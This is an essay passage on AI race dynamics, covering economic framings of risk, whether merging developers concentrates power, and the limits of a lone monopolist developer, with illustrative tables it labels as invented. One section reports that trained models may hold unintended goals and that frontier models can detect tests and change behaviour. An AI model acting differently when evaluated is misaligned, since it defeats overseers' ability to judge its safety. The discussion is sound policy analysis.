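Who defines harm depends partly on who gets invited to discuss it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that warnings of all-powerful AI encourage investment, weaken the case for regulation, and let a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Chatham House (2023) similarly argues that describing AI development as a race favours a narrow, mostly Western idea of progress that values sheer scale. A country could instead measure its success by, for example, how open and transparent its institutions are. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, suggests that people fear superintelligence partly because they equate intelligence with dominance, a habit he connects with the history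 of eugenics and colonialism.

The claim about regulation looks weaker now that California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that address catastrophic risk. Talk of a race with China seems to have been more useful to companies that want fewer rules. The troubled history of an idea also doesn't show that a particular machine would be safe. But developers still define many of the dangers they promise to avoid. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" enough to deserve its help, and the companies that made promises in Seoul chose their own risk thresholds.

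Economists' usual way of adding up costs can also obscure who bears them. In the smoky town, the right tax raised $105 from the factory, and the neighbours still suffered $105 of damage. Pigou's rule makes the factory produce the right amount, but it does not require the government to give the neighbours the money. Legal damages go to the victims, but only if they can sue and the company can pay.

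Economists base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid a risk, which depends on what they can afford. A poorer person who could afford only $7 for protection that someone else would buy for $70 would appear to value her life at $700,000 instead of $7 million. A company that used these figures would count the same danger at a tenth of the cost when it fell on people like her.

An economist could fairly reply that a simple model can still identify a bad incentive. A company that keeps the profit from a release and bears only a hundredth of the possible loss will take too much risk, whoever the victims are. The same reasoning applies to harms that exist now. When a system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person also bears a harm that somebody else caused, so the framing does not force anyone to choose between present and future victims. Economists can also give more weight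 to losses among the poor, or use the same value for every life.

The economic framing is enough to identify a bad incentive but not to decide what to do about it. A regulator has to choose which harms to measure and whose losses to count, but an economic model contains only the harms and losses that someone has already put into it.

### Fewer rivals, more power

The economic framing neglects power, and this omission matters most when the proposed remedy is a merger. In the 2013 race model, going from five teams to two could cut the risk of disaster from 60 per cent to zero. But in that model any AI that works as intended counts as a success, whatever its owner intends. A merged team that used a safe system to rule everyone else would score as well as one that used it to cure diseases.

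Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of aligned AI among the catastrophes a race could cause. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would itself undermine liberal democracy, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States. Both racing and merging can therefore give a few people too much power.

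Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a successful developer would seize lasting power if it had strong rivals to restrain it, and a 20 per cent chance if it had none. The table treats such a seizure and any other catastrophe as equally bad. All the numbers are invented.

| | Risk of losing control of AI | Total risk, including a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous race, rivals stay separate | 60% | 62% |
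| Dangerous race, rivals merge | 10% | 28% |
| Milder race, rivals stay separate | 12% | 16% |
| Milder race, rivals merge | 5% | 24% |

Merging more than halves the total risk when the race is very dangerous but increases it when the race is milder. Someone who looked only at the middle column would recommend a merger in both cases.

Some writers propose putting advanced AI research in a single international project, so that no company or country would own the result. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy, and note that such a project faces some of the same obstacles. Sharing control among many governments makes a seizure of power harder, but it also gives each government a chance to block decisions the others need to make.

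A rule that applies to every developer avoids part of the trade-off because it slows them all while leaving the companies separate. But it still gives considerable power to whoever enforces it. Courts, legislators or other governments would need to oversee an inspector who could monitor and stop any large training run.

### A developer with no rivals

In the 2013 model, a team with no competitors chooses total safety. It can do so because total safety is one of its options and it knows exactly how to achieve it. A real developer with no rivals would have neither that option nor that knowledge.

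Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for doing what its trainers want, but that many goals could produce the same behaviour. A model that behaved well in training could behave very differently in new circumstances. Frontier models can also often detect tests, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A patient monopolist might therefore spend an extra year on tests and still approve a dangerous model.

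The danger does not end with the first success either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that serious misalignment might appear only in later, more powerful systems. If a careful monopolist faced an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe with each new generation of AI, the total chance over 20 generations would be about 18 per cent. Success could also make later generations riskier. Rendall and colleagues fear that governments and companies would become complacent after apparently aligning AGI. They think states have become complacent about nuclear deterrence in the same way, because it has not yet failed.

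A developer with no competitors can also make a decision that some of its own staff know is bad. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and all seven astronauts died. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but no other organisation was about to launch a shuttle first. Managers at an AI monopoly would still compete with each other for promotion, and they could have similar reasons to disregard a warning if their careers depended on a release date.

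Merging the five careful groups in the example into one developer would reduce the chance of a mistaken release from 41 to 10 per cent, because there would be fewer separate opportunities for error. But the merged developer would have no competitor with a reason to expose its mistakes, and perhaps nobody outside it would have the skill to find them.

Competition could still be the larger part of the problem, because it makes these other failures more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. In Gan's model, a common rule cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, mostly by giving safety research more time. Those figures depend on assumed numbers, but even in the model some risk remained after the race ended.

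Extra time also helps only if the developer uses it well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's systems are no more capable than the developer knows how to handle. The developer has to measure both its systems' capabilities and its own ability to handle them, then stop when the capabilities get too far ahead. Racing makes it harder to stop, so the measurements become less useful. A monopolist could stop more easily, but it might measure badly or ignore the results, so it would still need outside evaluators with the power to delay a release.
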